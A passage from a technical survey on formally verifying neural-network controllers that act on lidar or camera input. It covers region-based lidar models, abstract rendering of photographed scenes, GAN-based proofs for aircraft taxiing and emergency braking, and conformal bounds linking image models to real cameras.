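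### A lidar that is exactly linear in each region

An earlier sensor model handles jumps by splitting the space wherever they occur. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) study a robot that moves among polygonal obstacles on a flat floor. Its lidar sends laser beams in fixed directions and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. If a beam at angle φ hits a wall at x = 10, the distance is (10 − x)/cos φ, which is linear in the robot's position because φ is constant.

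A lidar reading jumps when the beam moves past a corner and hits a wall farther away. Sun and colleagues therefore draw a line from every corner backwards along every beam direction and cut the floor along these lines. Within each resulting region, every beam hits the same wall, so the lidar readings are exactly a linear function of the robot's position, plus a constant. Because the robot's dynamics are linear too, a single query can include the sensor, the policy and the dynamics, and check whether the robot can get from region s to region s′ in one step. The answers form a finite-state machine, and any region from which no path leads to an obstacle is safe for all time.

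The machine does not record where in a region the robot arrived, so the computed set of safe starting positions may leave out some safe positions but never includes an unsafe one.

Dividing the floor into regions is fast, but there can be many of them. With 8 corners and 8 beams there were 111 regions, and with 12 corners and 298 beams there were 142,487, which took 87 seconds to compute. Analyzing the network takes much longer. For a policy with 182 ReLUs in two layers, it took about three and a half hours to find the possible on-off patterns within one region, and then 194 seconds to check one transition. These steps were timed separately, and no complete safe set was reported.

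The linearity depends on the robot never turning. If the heading can change, φ becomes part of the state and the divisor cos φ is no longer constant. *Case Study* (2019) uses a vehicle that does turn, a small racing car that steers by lidar, to test how existing verifiers scale with the number of beams and the size of the network.

### From drawn lines to photographed scenes

An image of two lines on a blank background omits almost everything in a real camera image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains an image generator instead, on the grounds that no interpretable equation covers complex scenes. Other researchers keep the explicit geometry and give up exact pixel values where necessary.

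Some geometric methods divide the space of camera positions into regions within which the image does not change. A policy without memory takes the same action throughout a region, so running it once per region replaces a verification query. The images stay exact, but finer pixels and more detailed scenes increase the number of regions. Habeeb and colleagues (2023) verified camera-based systems with explicit 3D scenes. Their procedure also collects unsafe runs for retraining the policy, as *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes. In 2024 they used interval images, which give each pixel a range containing every colour it can take across a set of camera positions. Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, and the camera can shift but not rotate.

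*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds each pixel with linear functions instead of a fixed range. It splits a scene into objects, bounds how each one moves in the image, and then reassembles the image. Combined with reachability analysis, this gives sound over-approximations of the closed loop for three Gym tasks, including the pendulum, though their scenes are still simple drawings.

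*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends such bounds to scenes reconstructed from photographs. A Gaussian splat scene consists of many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to pictures of a place. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image, computes how strongly each one covers a given pixel, and blends their colours from front to back. The method propagates linear bounds through these steps to get from a range of camera poses to a range of colours for every pixel.

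Blending requires sorting the blobs by distance, and a range of camera poses can leave their order uncertain. If one bounds each place in the sorted list separately, the same blob can count several times and make the pixel too bright. Li, Ji and colleagues compare the blobs in pairs instead. If blob i has colour cᵢ and covers the pixel with strength aᵢ, the pixel's colour is the sum over all blobs of

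aᵢ · cᵢ · (the product of 1 − aⱼ over all blobs j in front of i).

This gives the same result as sorting for any single pose, but tighter bounds over a range of poses. In an example with three blobs, the upper bound on the red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value in random samples was 0.574.

In full scenes the bounds are much looser. For each pixel, Li, Ji and colleagues measure the distance between the upper and lower colour bounds, which is 1.73 if the pixel could be any colour from black to white. For sideways camera shifts of up to 2 metres in a scene with trees, the mean distance was 0.27, compared with 0.06 in sampled images. In a garden scene, shifts of up to 5 centimetres gave 1.10, compared with 0.08. Splitting the range of poses tightens the bounds but takes longer.

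In a second paper with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) add neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network gives the colour and density at each point in space. They pass the bounded images to other networks. In one experiment, a camera circles an object while a classifier has to name it correctly. They divide the circle into small intervals and try to certify each one.

| Object | Scene | Intervals | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
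|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 h |
| Car | Splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Truck | Splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Airplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 h |

The camera is 40 metres from the airplane made of splats, so each interval covers about 4 millimetres of the camera's path. Part of the gap between the sampled and certified percentages comes from bounding each pixel independently. The classifier then has to be correct even on images that combine one pixel's colour from one camera position with its neighbour's colour from another, which no real camera would produce.

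Ji and colleagues also certify an object detector and a pose estimator but leave policies to future work, so neither paper on abstract rendering verifies a closed loop. Their guarantees assume the reconstructed scene is accurate.

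## Aircraft taxiing: a trained image generator in place of the camera

Geometric camera models need an explicit description of the scene. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network trained to produce the images. This generator takes the state of an aircraft taxiing along a runway and outputs an image that a camera on its right wing might take. Connecting the generator to the policy gives a single network that maps states to actions, and a standard verifier can check this combined network.

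The state consists of p, the distance in metres from the centreline, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. The training images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. Katz and colleagues shrink them from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or 128 numbers. In the policy, a small network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule then sets the steering angle in degrees:

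φ = −0.74·(estimated p) − 0.44·(estimated θ).

The policy steers once a second. The aircraft travels at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so in each twentieth of a second

new p = p + 0.25·sin θ,

new θ = θ + 0.05·tan φ,

with θ in radians. For small angles, steering by φ degrees turns the aircraft by about φ degrees per second. An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and parallel to it steers by 3.7 degrees, and a second later it is heading about 3.7 degrees inwards.

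### Training the generator and joining it to the policy

The generator is trained as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks. The generator produces an image from a state and some random numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from those in the training data. The two networks are trained against each other, and only the generator is kept afterwards. The random numbers are called latent variables, and they represent everything that can differ between two images taken in the same state, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. Katz and colleagues use two latent variables and limit each to the range from −0.8 to 0.8.

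A good image generator is usually a large convolutional network, which is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to imitate the large one's output, a step known as distillation. The small network has four layers of 256 ReLUs. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the parameter counts as 2.76 million for the large generator and 232,000 for the small one.

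The joined network's four inputs are p, θ and the two latents, so a verifier can work with a four-dimensional box instead of a set of 128-dimensional images, which nobody knows how to describe. The pixels disappear even as intermediate values, because no ReLU separates the generator's last layer from the policy's first and the two merge into one linear layer. This is why the joined network, which Ladner and colleagues list at 203,000 parameters, is smaller than the generator alone. It contains 1,024 ReLUs from the generator and 32 from the policy, far fewer than the 34,816 that the hand-built runway camera needs for a 256-pixel image.

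### Two properties on a grid

Katz and colleagues check two properties:

- P1: the aircraft stays on the runway, so p never goes beyond 10 metres on either side.
- P2: the policy steers the aircraft toward the centre, so the reachable set shrinks to a region around the centreline and stays there.

The method divides the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. p ranges from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees, so each cell is 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can output for any state in the cell and any permitted latents. Inserting these extreme values into the equations of motion gives a rectangle that contains every possible next state. Every cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as a successor of the original cell.

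The result is a finite graph with 16,384 nodes. Following its arrows gives the reachable set at every later step. If that set stops changing, the analysis covers all future time. For P2, the aircraft starts anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the correct heading. The reachable set shrinks, then stops changing after 20 to 22 simulated seconds, depending on the implementation.

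Checking P1 requires a search in the opposite direction. The search marks the cells off the runway as unsafe, then every cell with an arrow into a marked cell, and so on until no new cells appear. Any cell still unmarked is a safe place to start. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeat this analysis in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* and prove P1 for 90% of the cells. The aircraft can start safely anywhere across the runway's width if its heading error is small enough.

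### Which images the proof covers

These results hold for every image the small generator can produce with latents between −0.8 and 0.8, even if the latents change arbitrarily from one second to the next. The generator is a surrogate for the camera, so its images can differ from the camera's.

The generator may produce images that no camera would take. These cannot make a proof wrong, but they can make a safe system impossible to verify. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* criticises latents because they have no physical meaning, so researchers have to choose wide ranges for them, and the verifier considers far more images than the camera ever produces. The lack of physical meaning also means that nobody can translate the range from −0.8 to 0.8 into a range of lighting or weather conditions.

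The more dangerous case is a camera image that the generator cannot produce, because the proof does not cover it. To measure how much the generator misses, Katz and colleagues propose a recall metric based on the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. If all the distances are small, the generator has avoided a common failure of GANs, which is to drop whole kinds of training images.

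A small distance is weaker than coverage because the policy may react differently to the real image than to its generated neighbour. Earlier work had already attacked this policy by adding noise to its images. The neighbour must also have been generated for the same state as the real image. If an image taken 3 metres from the centreline resembles only the images generated for 5 metres, the proof does not cover it. The metric applies only to collected images, in this case from a simulator, so good recall on them is no evidence that the generator covers images with rain on the lens or different runway markings.

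Akinwande and colleagues estimated the small generator's typical error by comparing 1,002 simulator images with its output for the same states, with both latents set to zero. The root mean square error was 0.041 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The generator had an advantage, because the large network it imitates was trained on those same images. A newer image model with 50,000 parameters had an error of 0.037 without being trained on them.

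With the pendulum, a proven bound on the surrogate's error could turn the surrogate into an over-approximation. This is difficult with the image generator because every pixel would have to be allowed to deviate from its generated value, which brings back the 128 inputs that the generator was meant to remove. One would also have to prove that the bound holds for all camera images, which is impossible from a finite set of images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) acknowledges that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but says that the method allows an analysis beyond simulations and tests.

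### One-step error and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues use the same generator and policy but improve the analysis. They attribute the grid method's looseness to two sources.

One-step error is the gap between the true set of next states and the computed one within a single control period. It arises because the grid method bounds the policy and the dynamics separately, as if any steering angle could occur in any state of the cell. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy estimated the state perfectly. After one second the heading would be about

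θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ = 0.56θ − 0.74p.

This expression varies by 0.39 degrees over one cell. The grid method adds the full width of the cell, 0.47 degrees, to the full range of steering angles, 0.33 degrees, and gets 0.80 degrees, about twice the true variation.

Multi-step error arises when the method converts the computed set back into grid cells. If the set touches even the corner of a cell, the method treats the whole cell as reachable and starts the next step from all of it. Even the exact range of 0.39 degrees usually crosses the border between two cells, and the conversion then widens it to 0.94 degrees. Each kind of error enlarges the set that the other acts on in the next step.

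### Composition and unrolling

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues add the dynamics to the model, so that the analysis tracks which steering angle belongs to which state. They call this "composition" and try it in two ways.

The first approach is to add the equations of motion to the network as another layer and give the combined network to alpha-beta-CROWN. This failed on the taxiing system, although the verifier supports both sine and tangent. With perfect estimates, the steering angle would never exceed about 21 degrees anywhere on the grid, but the verifier's loose initial bounds on it extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent goes to infinity. The bounds on the tangent therefore became infinite, and the verifier could not refine them. Limiting the steering angle to a range already proven for it, with the two extra ReLUs used for actuator limits, might have avoided this.

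In the second way, a program called nnenum first analyzes the joined network exactly. It splits the inputs into pieces on which every ReLU is fixed as on or off, and stores each piece with its linear formula for the steering angle. This pairing, called a star set, preserves the link between state and action. The method works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

The equations of motion are not linear, so Cai and colleagues replace them with a linear approximation around the centre of each star set and add a bound on the error. For the position, the error in one update is at most

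0.125·|sin θ|·(θ − θ*)²,

where θ* is the heading at the centre. If the set is as wide as one grid cell, this is at most about a thousandth of a millimetre. Nearly all of the one-step error in the grid method therefore came from losing the link between state and action, and the curvature of the equations mattered very little.

Composition still leaves multi-step error, because the result has to be converted back to grid cells. Cai and colleagues make this conversion less often by unrolling the loop. They join two copies of the whole loop in sequence, as NSVerify does with its constraints, and convert to cells only after the second step. The two-step model has six inputs, since each step has its own two latents. They also compute the reachable set after the first step, because they could otherwise miss a collision with the edge of the runway at that step.

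From a single starting cell, the grid method finds 18 possible successors and composition finds 13. The table shows how the difference grows. "Baseline" is the original grid method, and the converged sets are for P2.

| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the converged set | Simulated time to converge | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not reported |
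| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 h |
| Composition, two steps | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 h |

The baseline's converged set is 175% larger than the two-step one. Most of the improvement comes from composition. Unrolling a second step removes another 143 cells but takes 77 times as much computing time, summed over several machines. Cai and colleagues did not try three steps on this system.

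All three methods prove P2 here, so the smaller sets only describe more precisely where the aircraft ends up. On harder problems, the extra precision determines whether the proof succeeds. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method proves P1 after 3 simulated seconds. With a less-trained policy that returns to the centre more slowly, the baseline fails at 15 seconds and both new methods succeed. Cai and colleagues also apply composition and unrolling to an emergency braking system, where the one-step method cannot prove any state safe at the original control frequency.

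### Steering more often than once a second

A policy that steers once a second is slow. More frequent steering normally improves control, but it makes the grid analysis worse. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the share of cells for which they could prove P1 at different frequencies:

| Steering updates per second | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
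| Continuous, with their new method | 84% |

Multi-step error explains the decline. At a heading of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves less than a centimetre sideways in a hundredth of a second, about a twentieth of a cell. If this movement takes it across a cell border, the analysis counts the whole next cell as reachable. The computed reachable set can therefore advance by one cell in every update, or 100 cells in a second, while the aircraft crosses five.

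In their alternative method, they assume the policy steers continuously. Around each cell, they replace the joined network with a linear function plus a band of uncertainty, which turns the closed loop into a differential equation. CORA, a program for such equations, then tracks the aircraft through a whole time step without returning to the grid at every steering update. If the aircraft could leave the region where they fitted the linear function, they enlarge the region and repeat the calculation.

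The linear function replaces a network that already includes a substitute for the camera, so the method needs a proof that the network's output stays within the band. For about 80% of the cells, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum could not determine whether it does, even though alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. Most of the remaining queries succeeded, but a few found outputs about 5% outside the band. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened the bands by 10%, which reduced the verified share only from 84% to 83%. Both figures depend on the bands, which may be too narrow in some of the cells without a proof.

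Verifiers have since become much better at these queries. Sixty of the queries form the LinearizeNN set in the annual competition, with extra connections that carry the inputs through to the output so that a verifier can compare the two. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all sixty in 2026. The network stays within the band in 59 cases and leaves it in one, so at least one band was too narrow. The competition allowed an average of 15 minutes per query. If the other cells are no harder, checking all 16,384 would take at most about 4,100 hours, close to the computing time for two-step unrolling.

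## Emergency braking: longer horizons and more faithful image models

The taxiing policy acts once a second. Cai and colleagues also built a harder test, in which a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle ahead and the policy issues a braking command 20 times a second. The state consists of the distance d, from 0 to 60 metres, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. A perception network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network receives that estimate and the true speed, and chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read out of the released model, one step is

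new d = d − 0.05·v,

new v = v − 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u).

These equations are linear, so they need no approximation. A trained generator again replaces the camera. It takes the distance and four latent variables, which each lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and can change at every step.

Cai and colleagues divide the states into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. To prove a cell safe, the verifier must show that the car stops in time from every state in the cell, for every image the generator can produce.

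For much of the grid, the car's dynamics alone determine whether it collides. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop at full braking, and no policy can prevent a collision from roughly 32% of the states. Even without braking, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second, which is enough to stop it in time from about another 38%. The policy and its camera affect the outcome only in the remaining 30%.

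### A car that moves less than one cell per step

Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions for 3,463 cells. Their one-step analysis, which had worked for the aircraft, proved none of the other 6,537 safe, even those where the car is far away and almost stationary.

The cause is multi-step error. One cell covers distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 0.3 metres per second. A car at 59.4 metres and 0.3 metres per second rolls 1.5 centimetres in one step, into the neighbouring cell. The analysis then continues from every state in that cell, including a car at 58.8 metres still moving at 0.3 metres per second, which rolls into the next cell. After about a hundred steps the computed set reaches the obstacle, although the actual car stops within 3 centimetres.

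With fewer conversions to cells, two-step unrolling proved 384 cells and three-step unrolling 2,669, which left 3,868 open. Beyond three steps, the network became too large to verify in practice. Cai and colleagues therefore tried slowing the policy down:

| Commands per second | Cells with a collision in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Open after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
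| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

(An appendix to their paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second. The table follows the main text.)

The number of proofs depends almost entirely on the time between conversions to cells. Converting every 0.1 seconds gives 384 proofs at 20 commands per second and 390 at 10. Converting every 0.2 seconds gives 2,892 proofs at 10 commands per second and 2,859 at 5. A longer interval gives the car time to drop into a lower speed band before the analysis rounds its state to a whole cell again.

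A slower policy also brakes slightly worse, as the second column shows, and a proof about it does not cover the original policy. The car coasts to a stop in time from every state in roughly 3,800 cells, so those cells can be proved safe without considering the camera. At the original frequency, the three-step analysis proved fewer cells than that, so at this stage the grid limited the analysis more than the images did.

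### Deciding every cell

Akinwande and colleagues kept the greyscale generator and the policy, and changed the analysis. They use the grid only to divide up the starting states. From each cell they follow the car for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to coast to a halt. They apply these methods in order, each to what the previous ones left undecided:

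1. Falsification simulates thousands of random starting states and latents from the cell. If any run ends in a collision, they repeat it in higher-precision arithmetic and mark the whole cell unsafe.
2. Forward analysis bounds the states after each step, using the bounds from the step before. It proves the cell safe once the upper bound on the speed reaches zero, and fails if the lower bound on the distance reaches zero first. If it fails, the procedure tunes the lines that replace each nonlinear operation, and splits the cell into up to 36 smaller ones (144 for three stubborn cells).
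3. Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one query, with a time limit of an hour.
4. Backward analysis starts from the collision. It computes a set that contains every state from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the remaining time, and checks that the forward set at some intermediate step does not touch it.

Backward analysis can succeed where forward analysis fails because the forward set usually gets looser with every step. If the two analyses meet partway through the run, neither set has to cover all of it.

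The procedure decided all 10,000 cells. The table also includes a second experiment, with colour images and a new image model.

| Decided by | Greyscale, old generator | Colour, new image model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved safe | 6,536 | 4,677 |
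| Open | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left open, 3,867 turned out to be safe and one unsafe. Nearly all of the computing time, about 1,030 hours, went into these cells. The bounds in the proofs use 32-bit floating-point numbers, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that these bounds remain sound under rounding errors.

The table is evidence against putting many steps into one large query. Symbolic analysis decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues write that they do not yet know why it contributed so little. One likely reason is that unrolling helped Cai and colleagues by avoiding conversions to grid cells, and the new forward analysis makes no such conversions. The order of the methods also matters, because symbolic analysis received only the cells on which forward analysis had failed.

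The count for backward analysis needs a similar correction. Its 3,774 cells include all 2,669 that three-step unrolling had already proved, so it added 1,105 new ones, fewer than forward analysis did. On this benchmark, a composed model of a single step was essential, but copying it several times hardly helped once the analysis around it had improved.

### An image model with the sun as an input

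The greyscale result still applies to the old generator, whose latent variables have no physical meaning. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new image model with one latent variable, the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They call it a stochastic world model, which is a network that predicts what a system will observe and can produce different images for the same state.

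A linear layer turns the state into a coarse map of 4 by 4 points with 32 channels. Three further stages each double the resolution, up to 32 by 32. The sun's altitude z enters only at the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel h:

(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z).

Both γ and β are linear in z. The model applies this operation once to the last internal map and once to the image. Because the operation treats every point of a channel alike, the sun can change the image's brightness and colour but has little effect on where the car ahead appears. The positions of objects depend on the state.

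The choice of layers also makes the model easier to verify. Many image networks rescale their internal values by a standard deviation computed from the current input, and verifiers bound that division loosely. This model uses batch normalisation, which after training is just a fixed scale and shift. The only unusual operation is the product of γ(z) and h, since both factors vary. If x lies between x₁ and x₂, and y between y₁ and y₂, then (x − x₁)(y − y₁) cannot be negative, so

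xy ≥ y₁·x + x₁·y − x₁·y₁.

This lower bound is linear, and three similar products give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. The error of each is at most (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁), so the bounds are tight when both ranges are narrow.

The training images are 13,056 frames from 240 drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues compared the model and a greyscale version of it with the older generators on 2,487 frames from drives kept out of the training data. They measured root mean square error, as for the runway images, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

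| Image model | Parameters | Error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, old generator | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Greyscale, new model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour, old generator | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour, new model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The old generators get the average brightness about right but lose the structure of the scene. The comparison somewhat favours the new models because their training and test frames come from the same set of drives, while nobody outside the original project knows which images the old generators were trained on. The colour model also receives the sun's true altitude for each test frame, whereas the old generators run with their latents set to zero. Even with these advantages, the error of 0.118 is more than three times what the same kind of model achieves on the simpler runway images.

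The verifier lets the sun's altitude change at every step, although it was fixed during each training drive. A proof therefore also covers runs in which the sun moves from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This is sound, but it may prevent the verifier from proving that some safe cells are safe. Treating the altitude as a third state variable that never changes would exclude such runs but require a larger grid.

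With the new image model, the procedure decided over 80% of the colour benchmark. It had failed on only three of the 1,825 open cells and had not yet analysed the other 1,822. Akinwande and colleagues expect the full colour benchmark to take about 3,600 GPU-hours, judging by the greyscale run, where the last fifth of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours. With the old colour generator, the problem at 20 commands per second did not fit in the memory of their graphics processor.

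### The cost of attention layers

The colour result applies to a modified version of the released colour policy. The released version estimates distance with a network that contains an attention layer, the building block of transformers. Akinwande and colleagues replaced that network with a convolutional one that they trained themselves.

An attention layer computes how strongly each part of the image should influence every other part, and uses the results as weights in an average. The weights and the values they multiply both depend on the image, and computing the weights takes exponentials and a division. A verifier has to approximate all of these operations at once, and Akinwande and colleagues call efficient bounds for attention an open problem.

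To measure the computation required, they budgeted 10 GPU-hours for analyzing each of three perception networks. Each analysis started with the same block of 100 undecided cells and could move on to other blocks if it finished the first.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Time per proved cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.38 m |
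| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.38 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 58 min | 0.17 m |

For networks of equal size and accuracy, attention roughly doubles the computation needed for a proof. The large network needs about twelve times as much computation to verify as the convolutional one, but its distance estimates are more than twice as accurate. A developer who picks the easiest network to verify would therefore give up accuracy that the car could use.

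Cai and colleagues had verified most of a colour version with attention layers, but at 10 commands per second. Their three-step analysis verified 5,707 cells in 3,609 hours. For the greyscale policy at the same frequency, it verified almost the same number in 374 hours.

### One image for each state

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables. Their image model maps each state to exactly one image, so the verifier's only inputs are the state variables. They test it on three Gym tasks with 96-by-96-pixel greyscale images: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and swinging up a pendulum.

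They also change the training objective. One part penalises differences between the generated image and the real one, with extra weight on dark pixels, because the objects that matter are usually darker than the background. Another part penalises any difference between the actions the policy takes on the two images. This second part fits the image model to one particular policy, so a new policy may need a new model. Akinwande and colleagues, by contrast, train on images alone.

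A later version of the work by Geng, Zhou and colleagues adds a braking task. From the same starting sets and with the same verifier, the deterministic model gave reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than those from a generator with latents. The later version also measures how much of the looseness comes from the image model and policy, and how much from the dynamics. For starting sets one hundredth as wide as the whole region in each dimension, the image model and policy caused 36% to 62% of the looseness, depending on the task. For sets one tenth as wide as the region, they caused 83% to 96%. Splitting the starting set is therefore most useful where it narrows the range of possible images.

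The sets are smaller partly because the claim is weaker. A model with one image per state covers only one kind of lighting, and Geng, Zhou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in light. This hardly matters for a pendulum on a blank background, but it matters for a car, which has to brake in both daylight and dusk.

### From the image model to the camera

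All of these results, like the taxiing proofs, apply to a loop in which an image model replaces the camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the real camera, and even their test images come from a simulator.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues answer this objection with statistics. They run the loop k times from random starting states, once with the true camera and once with the image model, and record the largest distance between the two trajectories in each pair. They sort these k numbers and pick the one at position

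r = (k + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 pairs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded distance is therefore at least 95%. This method, conformal prediction, needs no assumptions about how the errors arise. Enlarging the reachable set by the chosen distance gives a set that contains the true trajectory with probability at least 95%.

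The margin can be expensive. The table shows the share of truly successful cells that the method proves with and without it.

| Task | Margin | Proved without margin | Proved with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Pole on cart | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

Geng, Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse on the third task to its sensitivity to small errors. The size of the target also matters, because the pole has to end within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of upright and the margin uses up almost half of that. The margin may be larger than necessary, since it sums the errors in all four state variables and applies the total to each one.

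A guarantee of this kind is weaker than a proof in other ways too. It holds for a start drawn at random from the whole initial region. The cart task divides that region into 3,600 cells, and any single cell could lie entirely within the failing 5%. Stronger guarantees need a lot of data. For a failure probability of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 runs to give any bound. The new runs must also resemble the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists changing surroundings, hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons conformal guarantees do not strictly hold once a robot is in use. In the Gym experiments, the "true" camera is a program that draws simple pictures, so the margin covers the gap to a simulator. The later version of the work drops the guarantee and leaves the transfer to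 the real system for future research.

Another approach uses no image model. The braking policy first estimates the distance and then acts on the estimate, so one can model the camera and perception network together as the true distance plus an error. The verifier then needs only a bound on that error, which conformal prediction can supply from recorded drives. But a bound that must hold at every step of a run becomes loose. A simple method divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. For 238 steps and 95% confidence, that leaves about 0.0002 per step. A probability that small requires at least 4,759 recorded runs and gives a bound close to the largest error recorded.

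*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bounds by letting them depend on the state. If a camera misjudges the distance by 2 metres from far away but only by 0.2 metres up close, a single bound has to assume 2 metres everywhere, while separate bounds for each region do not. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions and tests it on a small racing car with lidar. Since a reachable set can overlap several regions at once, the analysis splits into branches and merges similar ones to keep their number manageable. In both of that paper's case studies, the reachable sets were much smaller than with time-dependent bounds. The method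 does not depend on whether generated images are realistic, but it requires a policy with an intermediate estimate that can be compared with the truth, which a network that maps pixels straight to a braking command lacks.

Physically meaningful latents address a different part of the objection, because "safe for any altitude of the sun" names a condition that one can check on the road. In *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue for building world models this way in general. The sun's altitude was easy to include because the simulator records it. For real footage without such labels, *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) describes how to learn physical quantities from their approximate distributions instead of exact values. But the images may still be wrong, because the model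 could draw a low sun badly and has no input for rain, fog or a dirty lens.

A last reply is that failures found in world models also occur in reality. Akinwande and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues for this, but the support is weak. Ward and colleagues train a world model on a robot's successful runs and raise an alarm when the model becomes uncertain during operation. This method detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

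*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The team ran robot policies inside a large video model, found potentially unsafe behaviours, and reproduced examples with a real robot. Checked against more than 1,600 real trials, the video model also ranked policies accurately by success rate, although it underestimated the rates.

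Other results point the other way. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one set of simulated tasks, it selected pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeds less often in the second, for example because someone has moved a basket. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a related error in existing models, which tend to show a robot completing its task after a failed grasp.

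These are video models of robot arms, far larger than the image models in the braking proofs, so their error rates do not carry over. The direction of the error still matters, because if an image model does not reproduce a real failure near the edge of the safe region, the verifier can prove cells safe even though the real car crashes from them.

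## Control benchmarks: nonlinear dynamics inside a neural network verifier

The braking car has linear equations of motion, so most of the difficulty came from its camera. In many other control problems, the policy receives the exact state, but the equations of motion contain sines and products, which a MILP cannot express exactly. For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues trained a network to approximate the sine term, so their proof held only for that approximation. When the equations are known, one can instead calculate guaranteed bounds on them.

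### Enclosing a curve between straight lines

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, first break each equation into simple operations. The formula sin(x² + y − log z), for example, becomes

a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b, result = sin c.

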